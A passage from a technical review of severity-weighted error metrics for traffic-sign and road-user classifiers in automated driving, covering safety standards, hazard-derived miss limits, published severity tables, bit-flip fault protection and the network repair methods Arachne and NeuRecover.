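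Its main contribution is to include deliberately caused errors. Random test pictures provide no estimate of how often these errors will occur, and an attacker can choose the most dangerous junction. The ratings are less certain. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement instead of incident data or a panel of experts. Developers could use the workflow to find triggering conditions and C-FMEA to rate the confusions that each condition produces.

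### Standards and guidelines for AI

According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not explicitly mention DNNs. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 standard for AI in road vehicles, addresses weaknesses such as poor robustness and generalisation, and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and additional training on altered images. ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, covers vulnerability to attacks and unpredictable behaviour, and requires a rigorous justification of every safety claim. As Pavlitska and colleagues describe them, these two newer standards deal mainly with properties of the whole network, but a ranking of confusions could still form part of the justification under UL 4600.

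Two Japanese guidelines take a broader view of quality. The Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline (AIQM), from the research institute AIST, treats risk avoidance as a separate quality from AI performance. The QA4AI consortium's guidelines cover data, models, whole systems, development processes and customer expectations. Because these categories are so broad, developers still have to identify which confusions are dangerous for their own product.

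### A safety argument for the stop sign

A safety argument connects a goal for the vehicle to evidence about its parts. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives a suitable goal to start from, which is that the car must identify all stop signs in an urban environment early enough to stop comfortably. At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs about 39 metres to stop, so the system has to recognise the sign at least 40 metres before the stop line.

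Deriving a tolerable error rate is harder. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) criticises an earlier template by Bloomfield and colleagues for omitting this step. One of the template's sample claims is that the vehicle will have no more than 89 crashes per million miles. Another is that an object detector finds traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

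Salay and colleagues close the gap with what they call hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For the stop sign, the scenario is a junction with a crossing vehicle that cannot stop in time. The error sequence is any series of misreadings that means the car has not recognised the stop sign at 40 metres.

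A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how the limit follows. Suppose the developers allow 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour from this pattern, the car approaches five stop signs an hour, a crossing vehicle is in conflict with it at one approach in 20, and neither vehicle avoids the collision in one conflict out of five. If the car missed every stop sign, it would have

5 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 0.05 crashes per hour.

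It may therefore miss at most 10⁻⁸ / 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ of them, or one in five million. This is 100 times the rate obtained by applying the hardware target directly to each sign, because only one miss in 100 leads to a crash.

In Salay and colleagues' method, engineers next divide the limit between conditions that affect perception, such as rain or darkness. If 10% of approaches take place in such conditions with a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ and the rest have a miss rate of 10⁻⁷, the overall rate is 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, just within the limit. Finally, they convert these rates into limits on error patterns in individual camera images, which developers can test.

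The hazard analysis sets one shared limit for several cells in the stop sign's row of the confusion matrix. Misreading the sign as a priority road or speed limit sign, or missing it entirely, counts towards this limit because the car drives on in each case. Confusing it with another sign that requires stopping does not count. Reading a priority road sign as a stop sign falls under a different hazard with its own limit. Confirming a rate of one in five million through tests alone would require many millions of approaches to stop signs, so the safety argument also needs evidence about the rest of the system.

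Similar requirements exist for road users. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, a set of slides by Czarnecki that draws on Czarnecki and Salay (2019), gives a class-specific example in which the system must detect pedestrians on the road within 10 metres in at most half a second, with a probability of missing them of at most 10⁻⁹. His second set, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, distinguishes between failure types. Czarnecki allows an error probability of 10⁻⁹ for deciding whether something is blocking the lane ahead, but 10⁻⁴ for deciding whether that obstruction is a vehicle or a static object. The second limit is 100,000 times looser because the car can respond safely to either kind of obstruction without knowing which it is. More generally, he treats an error as irrelevant to safety if it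 leaves the set of safe actions unchanged.

Salay and colleagues' argument is limited because they assume that all other parts of the car work as designed. The basic version also treats all crashes as equally severe, although they discuss how to extend it.

### Maps, other sensors and repeated frames

If errors were independent, a single misread picture would hardly matter, because the car photographs the same sign many times and may also have a map and other sensors. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the sign is readable from 80 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car takes about 30 pictures of the sign before it is 40 metres away. If the network misreads 3% of pictures independently and the system goes by the majority, it misreads fewer than one sign in 10¹⁴.

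Successive pictures, however, show the same sign with the same dirt, glare or sticker. Suppose the network misreads 0.5% of stop signs in nearly every picture because they are in poor condition, and its remaining errors are scattered among the other signs. The error rate per picture can still be 3%, but the majority vote now fails at one sign in 200, which is 25,000 times the limit of one in five million.

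The evidence suggests that real errors lie between these extremes. Abrecht and colleagues note that a detector may find an object only sporadically over a short video sequence, although the picture hardly changes. A vote can remove many of these fluctuating errors. The setting studied by Liu and colleagues also partly supports the objection, because recognition improves as the car gets closer. But the best pictures may arrive after the car should have started to brake. Developers can account for both effects by measuring how often the system fails to recognise a sign by the 40-metre mark, instead of how many pictures it misreads.

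A map provides a more independent check, since dirt on a sign does not affect the map. If the map lacks 0.1% of stop signs and the camera system misses 0.5%, both would miss one sign in 200,000 if their errors were independent. But the signs missing from a map are often new or temporary, and a temporary sign at roadworks may also be small, tilted or partly hidden. If the camera system misses 10% of the signs that the map lacks, both miss one sign in 10,000. The car also needs a rule for when the map and the camera system disagree. Stopping whenever either indicates a stop sign is safest at a real stop sign, but it causes unnecessary stops where the map still shows a sign that has been removed.

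Lidar and radar cannot read the word "stop", but they can detect crossing traffic, which makes a crash after a misreading less likely. The calculation above already includes this benefit by assuming that vehicles avoid four out of five collisions, so it should not be counted twice. These sensors also help less at junctions where buildings or parked cars block the view. In Tempe, both detected the woman, but the same software processed their measurements, so neither provided an independent check.

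The objection therefore justifies a looser limit for a single picture, but not for errors that persist through the whole approach or coincide with gaps in the map. Czarnecki likewise calls for assessing the combined output of all sensors over time. In the same slides, which cite work from 2019, he concludes that developers could not yet show that machine learning alone was reliable enough for collision avoidance. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide an ASIL D requirement between two components that each meet ASIL B requirements, if they are sufficiently independent. Showing that a camera and a map are sufficiently independent would mean testing the camera on stop signs that the map lacks.

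## Severity tables for traffic signs and road users

C-FMEA requires developers to rate every confusion for one particular car, which takes a lot of work. They could instead take the weights from tables that several research groups have published. These tables disagree even about stop signs, because the researchers counted different harms and assumed different reactions by the car.

### Three severity levels for traffic signs

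In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida of the University of Tsukuba rated the severity of confusing each pair of signs in two datasets, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 types of sign, and ArTS, which has 24. Level 0 errors pose no safety risk, such as reading a pedestrian-crossing sign as a school-crossing sign. Level 1 errors have minor effects and are unlikely to cause an accident. Level 2 errors may cause a serious accident, such as reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h.

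The table below shows some of their ratings for stop signs.

| Collection | Other sign | Stop read as this sign | This sign read as stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Speed limit 60 | 2 | 2 |
| GTSRB | Speed limit 120 | 2 | 2 |
| GTSRB | Danger | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | Go right | 0 | 0 |
| ArTS | Speed limit 60 | 2 | 2 |
| ArTS | Speed limit 100 | 2 | 2 |
| ArTS | Front or right | 1 | 1 |
| ArTS | Front or left | 1 | 1 |

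Each of these errors has the same level as its reverse. Level 2 for a phantom stop sign makes some sense on a fast road, where a car that brakes abruptly may be hit from behind. In the hazard analysis above, however, a missed stop sign in a driverless car reached ASIL D and an unnecessary stop only ASIL A.

The zero ratings are harder to defend. A car that reads a stop sign as "go right" may turn into the junction without stopping, and one that reads it as a danger sign may slow down but still not stop. The two collections are also inconsistent, since "go right" gets level 0 in one and the very similar "front or right" gets level 1 in the other. Gao and colleagues explain the three levels with examples but do not justify the individual ratings, so a developer would have to check every cell before using the table. ArTS has no priority-road sign, so its table cannot rate the confusion that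 matters most at many European junctions.

Gao and colleagues adapted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to calculate a network's risk. Standard FMEA multiplies ratings for probability, severity and the chance of detecting a failure before it does harm. They left out detection because the car has to react to signs in real time. For the probabilities, they divided each cell of the confusion matrix by the total number of test pictures. The result is the weighted risk for the mix of signs in the test set.

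They gave the three levels scores of 0, 1 and 10. AlexNet, the weakest of their three networks, made 45 level 2 errors and 155 level 1 errors on 6,315 pictures, so its risk was

R = (45 × 10 + 155 × 1) / 6,315 = 0.096.

They then converted the risk R into a safety score, 1/(1 + R), which is 91.3% for AlexNet. Their best network, EfficientNetB0, had a risk of 0.031 and a safety score of 97.0%. AlexNet's risk is three times as high, but its safety score is 5.7 percentage points lower. The method only requires the severity scores to rise with the severity level, and the researchers chose the factor of 10.

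### Weighted voting between three networks

Gao and colleagues used the risk scores to combine AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 into one system. They set the weights on one half of the GTSRB test images and tested the system on the other. Each network's weight was inversely proportional to its risk on the first half, where the safety scores correspond to risks of about 0.087 for AlexNet, 0.036 for VGG16 and 0.019 for EfficientNetB0. Scaled to add up to one, the weights were 0.126, 0.301 and 0.573, respectively.

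In a weighted hard vote, each network names one class and the class with the most weight behind it wins. In a weighted soft vote, the system multiplies each network's class probabilities by its weight and adds them up. Suppose EfficientNetB0 gives a picture a probability of 0.45 for "stop" and 0.55 for "speed limit 60", while VGG16 gives "stop" 0.9 and AlexNet gives it 0.8. The combined probability of "stop" is

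0.573 × 0.45 + 0.301 × 0.9 + 0.126 × 0.8 = 0.63,

so the system outputs "stop". A weighted hard vote would output "speed limit 60", because EfficientNetB0 has more than half the weight and wins every time.

The researchers also tried an unweighted majority vote, an unweighted soft vote, and weights proposed by the language model GPT-4o, which they had given the severity table and the confusion matrices.

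| System | Accuracy | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Unweighted soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |
| Soft vote with GPT-4o's weights | 98.50% | 13 | 42 |

The soft vote with GPT-4o's weights was the most accurate, but the one with risk-based weights made fewer errors at both levels. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore choose a different system from one who uses the severity table, although the two votes differ by only two level 2 errors. The weighted soft vote made six fewer level 2 errors than EfficientNetB0 alone. When Gao and colleagues divided the pictures again at random, it made only two fewer (14 instead of 16) and made three more level 1 errors (28 instead of 25). On ArTS,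 VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 made no level 2 errors on their own, so voting could not reduce them.

Voting helped more on pictures altered to mislead the networks. The alterations were made with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes a picture in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. In the milder of two PGD tests on GTSRB, EfficientNetB0 alone fell to 55% accuracy and made 118 level 2 errors, while the weighted soft vote reached 62% accuracy and made 48 such errors.

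This comparison probably overstates the benefit. On unaltered pictures, the weighted hard vote had the same results as EfficientNetB0, as expected if that network decides every vote. Under the attack, the hard vote made 62 level 2 errors while EfficientNetB0 alone made 118, which suggests that the combined system was tested on different altered pictures. If so, the fairer comparison is between 62 and 48. An accuracy of 62% is also far too low for a car, even if most of the errors are mild.

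The severity table affects the vote only indirectly. Each network has one weight for all pictures, so a network that is excellent at stop signs but poor at speed limits has little influence on either. The system then outputs the class with the highest combined probability, even if that answer would be dangerous when wrong. Applying the expected-cost rule to the combined probabilities would use the table directly, but the experiment did not test this.

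### A cost matrix in euros

Liu and colleagues built a cost matrix that assigns an amount, in thousands of euros, to each confusion among the ten German signs in the experiment described earlier. They based these amounts on the estimated costs of traffic violations, including potential fines and vehicle damage.

The prices also determine how long the car waits before acting on a sign. As the car approaches, the system keeps a weighted average of each possible label's risk and accepts the label with the lowest risk only when that risk falls below a limit, €10,000 in the main simulations. Mistaking another sign for a roundabout sign, or the reverse, can be expensive, so in one simulated approach to a roundabout the system accepted the label only at the last of six time steps. Raising the limit leads to earlier decisions but a greater expected loss.

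The matrix gives costs of €135,000 and €103,000 for confusing a stop sign with a speed limit, but it is unclear which figure belongs to which error. According to the paper's formula, the rows are the true signs, so reading a stop sign as a speed limit costs €135,000 and the reverse costs €103,000. But in the paper's example, reading a speed limit as "stop" costs more than reading it as "construction", which is true only if the rows are the outputs. In that case, the two stop-sign figures are swapped.

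On either reading, the two errors differ by a factor of only 1.3. The same holds for the other signs. The nine costs in the stop sign's row average €115,000 and those in its column average €100,000, so missing a stop sign costs about as much as predicting one that is not there.

If the choice is only between "stop" and "speed limit", the rule that minimises expected cost outputs "stop" when its probability exceeds 43% or 57%, depending on how one reads the matrix. The threshold is 50% with Gao and colleagues' scores, which are 10 for both errors, and was about 1% with the cost ratio of 100 to 1 used earlier. Because both published tables give the two errors similar costs, using either one for this pair of signs would lead to almost the same decisions as ignoring severity and choosing the most probable class.

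### Why the sign tables disagree

The two sources agree that missed and phantom stop signs are about equally bad, but they disagree about confusions with warning signs.

| Confusion | Gao and colleagues (GTSRB) | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and speed limit | Level 2 in both directions | €135,000 and €103,000 |
| Stop and a warning sign | Level 0 in both directions (danger) | €110,000 and €82,000 (construction) |

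The tables differ partly because they count different harms. Gao and colleagues asked whether an error could cause an accident, and their scale doesn't count fines. Liu and colleagues included fines, which a driver may have to pay for ignoring a stop sign even at an empty junction. This may explain why every confusion in the stop sign's row costs at least €96,000.

The two groups also made different assumptions about how the car responds to a sign. Liu and colleagues linked each sign to an action, such as going slowly and cautiously for "construction". Gao and colleagues mentioned abrupt braking and acceleration as possible effects of a misread sign but did not define what the car does for each sign. Their severity score of zero for confusing stop and danger signs would be reasonable if the car slowed to walking pace and checked for traffic at every danger sign, but not if it only slowed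 a little.

Linking signs to actions does not guarantee consistent costs. Three of the ten signs in the euro matrix lead to the same action, and Liu and colleagues note that the car incurs no penalty for confusing them. Yet their matrix lists costs of up to €50,000 for some of these confusions.

The matrix's amounts are also implausibly high as averages for a single misread sign. For the costs of violations, Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Ayuso, Guillén and Alcañiz on traffic accidents with victims, so the matrix may show the cost once an accident has happened, without accounting for the probability that the error leads to one. As a rough check, the 25,900 incidents of unexpected braking in the Tesla inquiry would have cost about €2.7 billion at €103,000 each, but NHTSA found no crashes, injuries or deaths. The comparison is imperfect because those cars did not come to a complete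 stop, but multiplying each cost by the probability of an accident could change the costs by orders of magnitude. It would also restore much of the difference between the two stop-sign errors, because stopping unnecessarily is usually less likely to end in a crash than driving into a junction without braking.

### Pedestrians, vehicles and background

For road users, the direction of an error matters much more. Cheng and colleagues rate six confusions with one to four plus signs, with more signs for more severe errors.

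| True class | Output "pedestrian" | Output "vehicle" | Output "background" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | Correct | +++ |
| Background | + | + | Correct |

They give a missed pedestrian the highest rating because pedestrians are unprotected, and they would rate a missed bicycle the same. A missed vehicle is slightly less severe. Phantom pedestrians and vehicles get the lowest rating, but a phantom stop sign is a serious error in both sign tables.

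Developers still have to convert the plus signs into numbers. If each plus counts as one point, missing a pedestrian is four times as bad as detecting one who isn't there. The car should then choose "pedestrian" over "background" when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 20%. If each additional plus means ten times the harm, the ratio is 1,000 to 1 and the threshold is about 0.1%. Both conversions are consistent with the table, but the second would make the car brake far more often for shadows and bushes.

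The Tempe crash also shows a weakness in the middle ratings. Classifying a pedestrian as a vehicle gets two plus signs, presumably because the car still detects an object. In that crash, the error was about as harmful as classifying the woman as background, because Uber's software predicted that the "vehicle" would stay in the next lane.

### Severe errors caused by hardware faults

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub et al., 2021) used a simpler ranking to study errors caused by faulty memory. Cosmic radiation, for example, can flip a bit in a chip from 0 to 1. This can change one of a network's parameters (a weight fault) or an intermediate result (a neuron fault) and cause a misclassification without any error message.

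The researchers divided the classes into vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, other road users such as cars and trucks, and background. They counted an error as critical if the network predicted a class from a less vulnerable group than that of the true class. Mistaking a pedestrian for a car is critical, but mistaking a car for a pedestrian is not, because the automated car would usually behave at least as cautiously. Errors within a group are not critical either. Every critical error has a severity of about 1 and every other error about 0, so the weighted risk is the rate of critical errors.

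This rule largely matches Cheng and colleagues' table. Confusions that the table marks with two or more plus signs are all critical under the rule, and those marked with one are not. The rule is less convincing for pedestrians and cyclists. Because both belong to the vulnerable group, classifying the woman at Tempe as a cyclist in the next lane would not be critical.

For the test, Geissler and colleagues used 1,100 pictures from traffic cameras, 100 for each of 11 classes, all of which their network classified correctly when it had no faults. They then flipped one or ten bits at random positions in the network. They chose only bits that determine a number's sign or order of magnitude, since other bits had no relevant effect in earlier tests.

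Weight faults mostly made the network output "car", which was usually not critical. Neuron faults most often made it output "background", which is always critical when the picture shows a road user. As a result, up to about 41% of the errors from weight faults were critical, compared with up to about 78% for neuron faults. A plain count of errors would not have shown this difference. The most common critical error from weight faults was reading a pedestrian as a car, which accounted for about a fifth of the critical errors from those faults.

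The researchers also tested a way of preventing these errors. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small parameter multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, so 0.01 becomes about 3 × 10³⁶ and produces enormous values in the following layers. The researchers recorded the largest values that occurred in each layer on training pictures, then added a check that corrects anything larger. The simplest effective correction, Clipper, sets such a value to zero. Another, Backflip, estimates which bit has flipped and chooses a replacement accordingly.

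On a general photo collection, both methods reduced the errors caused by faults by a factor of more than 38. On the traffic-camera pictures, they prevented more than 99% of the cases in which weight faults caused a pedestrian to be classified as a car. For neuron faults, they prevented more than 91% of the most common critical confusions, in which a pedestrian or a car was classified as background.

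Critical errors fell roughly in proportion to all errors, so the severity ranking was not needed to find the best protection. It was mainly useful for confirming that the protection also reduced the dangerous errors. The experiment covers only errors caused by the faults, and the checks would not help a network that misclassifies a pedestrian when none of its bits are corrupted.

### The objection from traffic law

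In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters question the value of fine severity grades. They used the German road traffic regulations to list what a car must do for each kind of object, such as letting pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing. They then grouped objects that require the same actions from the car, which left 39 legal categories arranged in a tree.

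If an object could belong to either of two categories, a car might cautiously assume the one with the stricter duties. Mori and colleagues found only four candidates for this approach and rejected two of them, because confusing a motorway or a built-up area with something else leads to a badly wrong speed. They concluded that most confusions between legal categories lead directly to breaking a rule and are therefore critical. They suggest that networks may therefore not need to be trained with penalties based on the distance between classes in the tree.

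They left traffic signs for later work, but the argument extends to them, since most signs impose their own duties. The euro matrix partly supports this. Because its costs include fines, nearly every confusion is expensive, and the differences within a row are often small. There is little reason to trust a distinction between €96,000 and €99,500 in such a table.

In Gao and colleagues' results, by contrast, most of EfficientNetB0's errors were level 0, or harmless. Its accuracy of 98.13% corresponds to 118 errors on 6,315 pictures, of which 17 were level 2, 27 were level 1 and 74 (63%) were level 0. Some of the level 0 ratings are doubtful, as the stop-sign row shows, so the true share of harmless errors may be lower. Even so, developers who treated all 118 errors as equally critical would have no reason to repair the 17 dangerous ones first.

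Rule violations are also a poor measure of harm. Mori and colleagues note that German penalties typically increase when a violation hinders others, increase again when it damages property, and can be harsher still when it negligently injures someone. They also consider it worse to mistake a child for a dog than a dog for a child, but distance in the tree can't express this because it is the same in both directions. Their argument is a good reason to set a limit for most confusions, but the limits can differ. A few levels that account for direction would capture most of the distinctions the tables can support.

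### Distance and relevance to the planned path

Even a perfect table of classes would assign the same severity to missing a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb and one who is walking away across a field. The car's speed and distance often matter more than the class. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 111 metres from 130 km/h. If the network misses a pedestrian 80 metres ahead, the slower car has more than four seconds to correct the error before it must brake, while the faster one is already too close to stop.

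A metric can account for distance by giving more weight to errors on nearby objects. Suppose network X misses ten pedestrians in a test at 50 km/h, eight beyond 60 metres and two within 30. Network Y misses six, one beyond 60 metres and five within 30. A confusion matrix counts all these errors in the same cell, as pedestrians classified as background, and Y has fewer. But if a distant miss counts a tenth as much as a near one, the weighted totals are 2.8 for X and 5.1 for Y. X is the better network whenever a distant miss counts less than 3/7 as much as a near one.

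Distance alone is still a rough guide, because a pedestrian close to the car may be behind it or on the far side of a barrier. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* therefore assesses an error by its effect on the car's planned path. Even a large error has low risk if it does not affect the safety of the plan.

The method compares the scene as the car perceives it with other plausible versions of it, for example one with a pedestrian where the network detected only background. For each version, it considers many ways the road users might move and calculates a measure of danger, such as the time to a collision. This gives a range of possible risks for each scene. If the risk in a plausible scene is significantly higher than in the perceived one, the error is relevant to the driving task. Missing a pedestrian about to cross the car's path would therefore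 change the result much more than missing one on a footpath behind the car.

Such a method needs a planned path and a prediction of how others will move, and developers have neither when they test a classifier on individual pictures. Mistakes in the prediction can also make the risk estimate wrong. An estimate based on the paths that Uber's software predicted at Tempe would have rated the situation as harmless until it was too late.

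Developers can get part of the benefit with ordinary test pictures by recording each object's distance and position and dividing the important cells accordingly. For pedestrians misclassified as background, they could set a strict limit for those within the stopping distance and near the car's lane, and a looser one for all others. Each group then needs enough test pictures, and pictures of pedestrians directly in front of a moving car are the hardest to collect.

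## What practitioners asked for, and repair of one kind of error

Once developers know which errors are the most dangerous, they still have to remove them from the trained network. They usually retrain it with added pictures of the kind it misclassified. Retraining can change every parameter in the network, so it also affects how the network classifies pictures unrelated to the fault. The retrained network misclassifies some pictures that the old one classified correctly, and engineers call these new errors regressions. Repair methods change only a few parameters to limit regressions.

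### Requests from an informal workshop

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, presented one such method. Six of the seven researchers worked at the technology company Fujitsu, and the seventh at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. They held an informal workshop with practitioners from more than ten companies to discuss whether it is important to repair particular kinds of error. All the practitioners agreed that it is, and they gave examples of three kinds of requirement:

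- Developers should fix the failure types on which the network performs worst.
- Some classes matter more than others. Misreading a stop sign as anything else is very critical.
- Some failure types matter more than others. Misreading anything as a "go ahead" sign is very critical.

The stop-sign example concerns a row of the confusion matrix, and the "go ahead" example concerns a column. The request to fix the worst failure type concerns single cells, but "worst" here means most frequent, not most harmful. In network B from the earlier example, the two most frequent errors are stop signs read as "speed limit 30" and priority roads read as "stop", with 30 pictures each. A team that repaired the second error would reduce unnecessary stops but would not correct any of the misread stop signs.

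Tokui and colleagues attribute the interest in such requirements to the work of checking errors. If a failure could cause serious harm, engineers have to examine the images that the network misclassifies and explain why the remaining errors are acceptable. After an update, they have to repeat this work for every new error. An update that corrects 100 errors and introduces 60 others improves accuracy but leaves engineers with 60 unfamiliar failures to investigate. A company may therefore prefer an update that corrects ten errors and introduces none.

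The workshop is weak evidence about industry as a whole. Tokui and colleagues describe it in a few sentences, without naming the companies or saying how many practitioners made each request. The hosts had developed a tool for this purpose, and people who accept an invitation to such a meeting probably have some interest in the subject. Nobody put a number on "very critical", so the requests cannot provide weights for a cost matrix. They do show that practitioners can readily name errors they consider worse than others. Aisin, a Japanese car-parts supplier, provided some further evidence of the car industry's interest when it announced a related repair method for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image (*Our paper was presented at the 32nd IEEE International Conference on Software*, 2025).

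### How Arachne finds and changes parameters

NeuRecover builds on an earlier method called Arachne. In the *Arachne* paper, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) argued that users of a safety-critical classifier may want higher accuracy on one class even if it lowers accuracy on less important ones. In a later version, Sohn and colleagues note that reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit may be riskier than a mistake about a parking sign.

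Arachne takes a trained network, some images that the network misclassifies and a sample of images that it classifies correctly. It first searches for the parameters most likely to be responsible for the error. The 2019 version searches only the connections into the last layer, where the network computes one score per class. It rates each connection in two ways. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the connection's parameter would affect the error on the misclassified images. The forward impact, which is the parameter multiplied by the signal that passes through it, measures how much the connection contributes to the score.

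Arachne keeps the parameters with the largest gradients, 20 for each misread picture, and then discards any parameter if another has both a higher gradient and a higher impact. Suppose parameter p has a gradient of 0.9 and an impact of 0.2, q has 0.5 and 0.6, and r has 0.4 and 0.5. Arachne discards r, because q is higher on both, and keeps p and q. In one network that Sohn and colleagues repaired, the last layer has 4,096 × 10 = 40,960 connections. With five misread pictures, Arachne reduced these to 100 candidates and then to about five parameters on average.

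The next step is to find better values for these few parameters. Arachne uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method in which many candidate solutions move through the space of possible values and influence each other. Each candidate, or particle, is a full list of new values for the selected parameters. In every round, a particle's position x and velocity v change as follows:

v ← χ · (v + u₁ · (own best − x) + u₂ · (swarm's best − x)), then x ← x + v.

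"Own best" is the best position this particle has found so far, and "swarm's best" is the best any particle has found. The random numbers u₁ and u₂ vary how strongly each position attracts the particle, and the constant χ, about 0.73 in these experiments, slows the particle down. Sohn and colleagues used 100 particles and at most 100 rounds, and stopped early if ten rounds brought no improvement.

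To decide which position is best, Arachne inserts the values into the network, runs it on the pictures and calculates a fitness score:

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_pos + 1).

N_patched is the number of previously misread pictures that the changed network classifies correctly, and N_intact is the number of previously correct ones that it still classifies correctly. L_neg and L_pos are the losses on the previously misread and previously correct pictures, respectively. A loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the right answer, so the search can detect progress before any picture changes class.

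A weakness of this formula is that it can score a change that breaks correct pictures above one that repairs misread ones. With five misread pictures and 200 correct ones, as in some of the experiments, a change that repairs all five and lowers their loss from 2 to 0.5 raises the first term from 0.3 to 4. Another change might repair none of the five and break three of the 200, but make the network more confident about the rest, so that their loss falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The second term then rises from 182.7 to 188.6, which is a larger increase, so the search would select this change over the first.

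Sohn and colleagues first experimented on networks deliberately undertrained to make many errors. One dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and the most frequent error there was classifying a cat as a dog. Arachne received five pictures with this error and 200 that the network classified correctly. In 80% of 30 runs, it corrected at least one of the five without causing an error on any of the 200. On average, it reduced the number of cats classified as dogs by 27.5% in the training pictures and by 21.3% in the test pictures, but the repaired network misclassified more dogs.

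Retraining on the same few pictures often corrected more of the targets but caused more damage. For birds read as deer, another frequent error, retraining corrected 75% of the target pictures and Arachne corrected 44%. However, only 20% of retraining runs made a repair without breaking any of the 200 correct pictures, compared with 80% of Arachne runs. Neither method comes with a guarantee, but *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that guarantees the correct output for a chosen set of pictures.

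### The exchange between two classes

In the later version of Arachne, Sohn and colleagues replaced the particle swarm with a similar search method, differential evolution. When Arachne selects parameters, it now also avoids those that matter a lot for correct answers. Under the new fitness function, each correctly classified picture scores 1, so extra confidence about correct pictures can no longer make up for broken ones. A number α sets how much a target picture counts compared with one that was already correct.

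In the experiments with α, repairing errors in one class lowered accuracy on the class it was confused with. Sohn and colleagues again targeted the most frequent error in each dataset, which in CIFAR-10 was a cat read as a dog. With α = 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α = 1, the gain was 5.7 points and the loss was 3.8. In Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the most frequent error was a shirt read as a T-shirt. With α = 10, accuracy on shirts rose by about 19 points and accuracy on T-shirts fell by about 24.

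These repairs largely moved the boundary between two similar classes. This can be worthwhile if one error is much worse than the other. A car maker might accept several more priority-road signs classified as "stop" for each stop sign that the network no longer classifies as "priority road". But developers can make a similar trade-off without a repair by applying the expected-cost rule to the network's probabilities, so that it outputs "stop" at a lower probability. Neither Sohn and colleagues nor Tokui and colleagues compared their methods with this simpler option, so it is unclear how much changing the parameters adds.

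A repair should also work on pictures that the search did not use. In Sohn and colleagues' test on cats misclassified as dogs, Arachne corrected 83% of the errors used for the repair and 71% of those in a separate half of the test set. Over 15 combinations of network and error type, it corrected an average of 61% of the unseen errors, while Apricot, an older repair method based on retraining, corrected 10%. The unseen pictures all came from the same collections as those used for the repair. A network used on the road must also classify pictures from new places and in new weather, and *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) lists poor generalisation across domains among the weaknesses of conventional repair methods.

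Sohn and colleagues also repaired errors on a whole class, which is close to the practitioners' stop-sign request. They had trained a network to classify faces as male or female, using a collection in which 22% of the pictures showed women. The network misclassified 13.2% of the women before the repair and 11.5% after it, but the error rate for men at least doubled, to 5.6%. A requirement that protects one class therefore also needs to limit errors on the others.

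### NeuRecover and the training history

According to Tokui and colleagues, the 2019 version of Arachne causes regressions because it searches for responsible parameters using only misclassified images. Changing a parameter that contributes to both an error and many correct classifications may fix the error but break the correct classifications. NeuRecover is designed to identify such parameters from the network's training history.

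Training runs in epochs, each of which is one pass through the training pictures. NeuRecover compares the finished network with a copy from an earlier epoch. It looks for regressed pictures, which only the earlier copy classified correctly, and improved pictures, which only the finished network classifies correctly. There are many of both even late in training. In one experiment, a network called VGG16 trained for ten epochs on CIFAR-10. In the last epoch, about 488 of the 10,000 test pictures regressed and 477 improved, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

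Tokui and colleagues assumed that an error should be fairly easy to correct if the network once gave the right answer. They also assumed that they could prevent regressions by leaving alone the parameters behind recent improvements. NeuRecover therefore makes five lists of parameters:

- B_reg and F_reg are those with the largest gradient and the largest forward impact on regressed pictures.
- B_imp and F_imp are those with the largest gradient and the largest forward impact on improved pictures.
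- W_diff are those whose values changed most between the two epochs.

It then selects the parameters to change with the set formula

W_localized = (B_reg ∩ F_reg) ∩ W_diff \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp).

The sign ∩ keeps only what appears in both lists, and \ removes anything that appears in the list after it. Suppose parameters a, b and c appear in both lists for the regressed pictures, but only a and b changed much in the last epoch. If b also appears in both lists for the improved pictures, NeuRecover changes only a. NeuRecover examines all fully connected layers (layers in which every unit receives signals from the whole previous layer), while the 2019 version of Arachne examines only the last one.

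NeuRecover then runs a particle swarm search, with a different fitness function:

fitness = (N_patched / |I_neg| + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + α · (N_intact / |I_pos| + 1) / (L_pos + 1).

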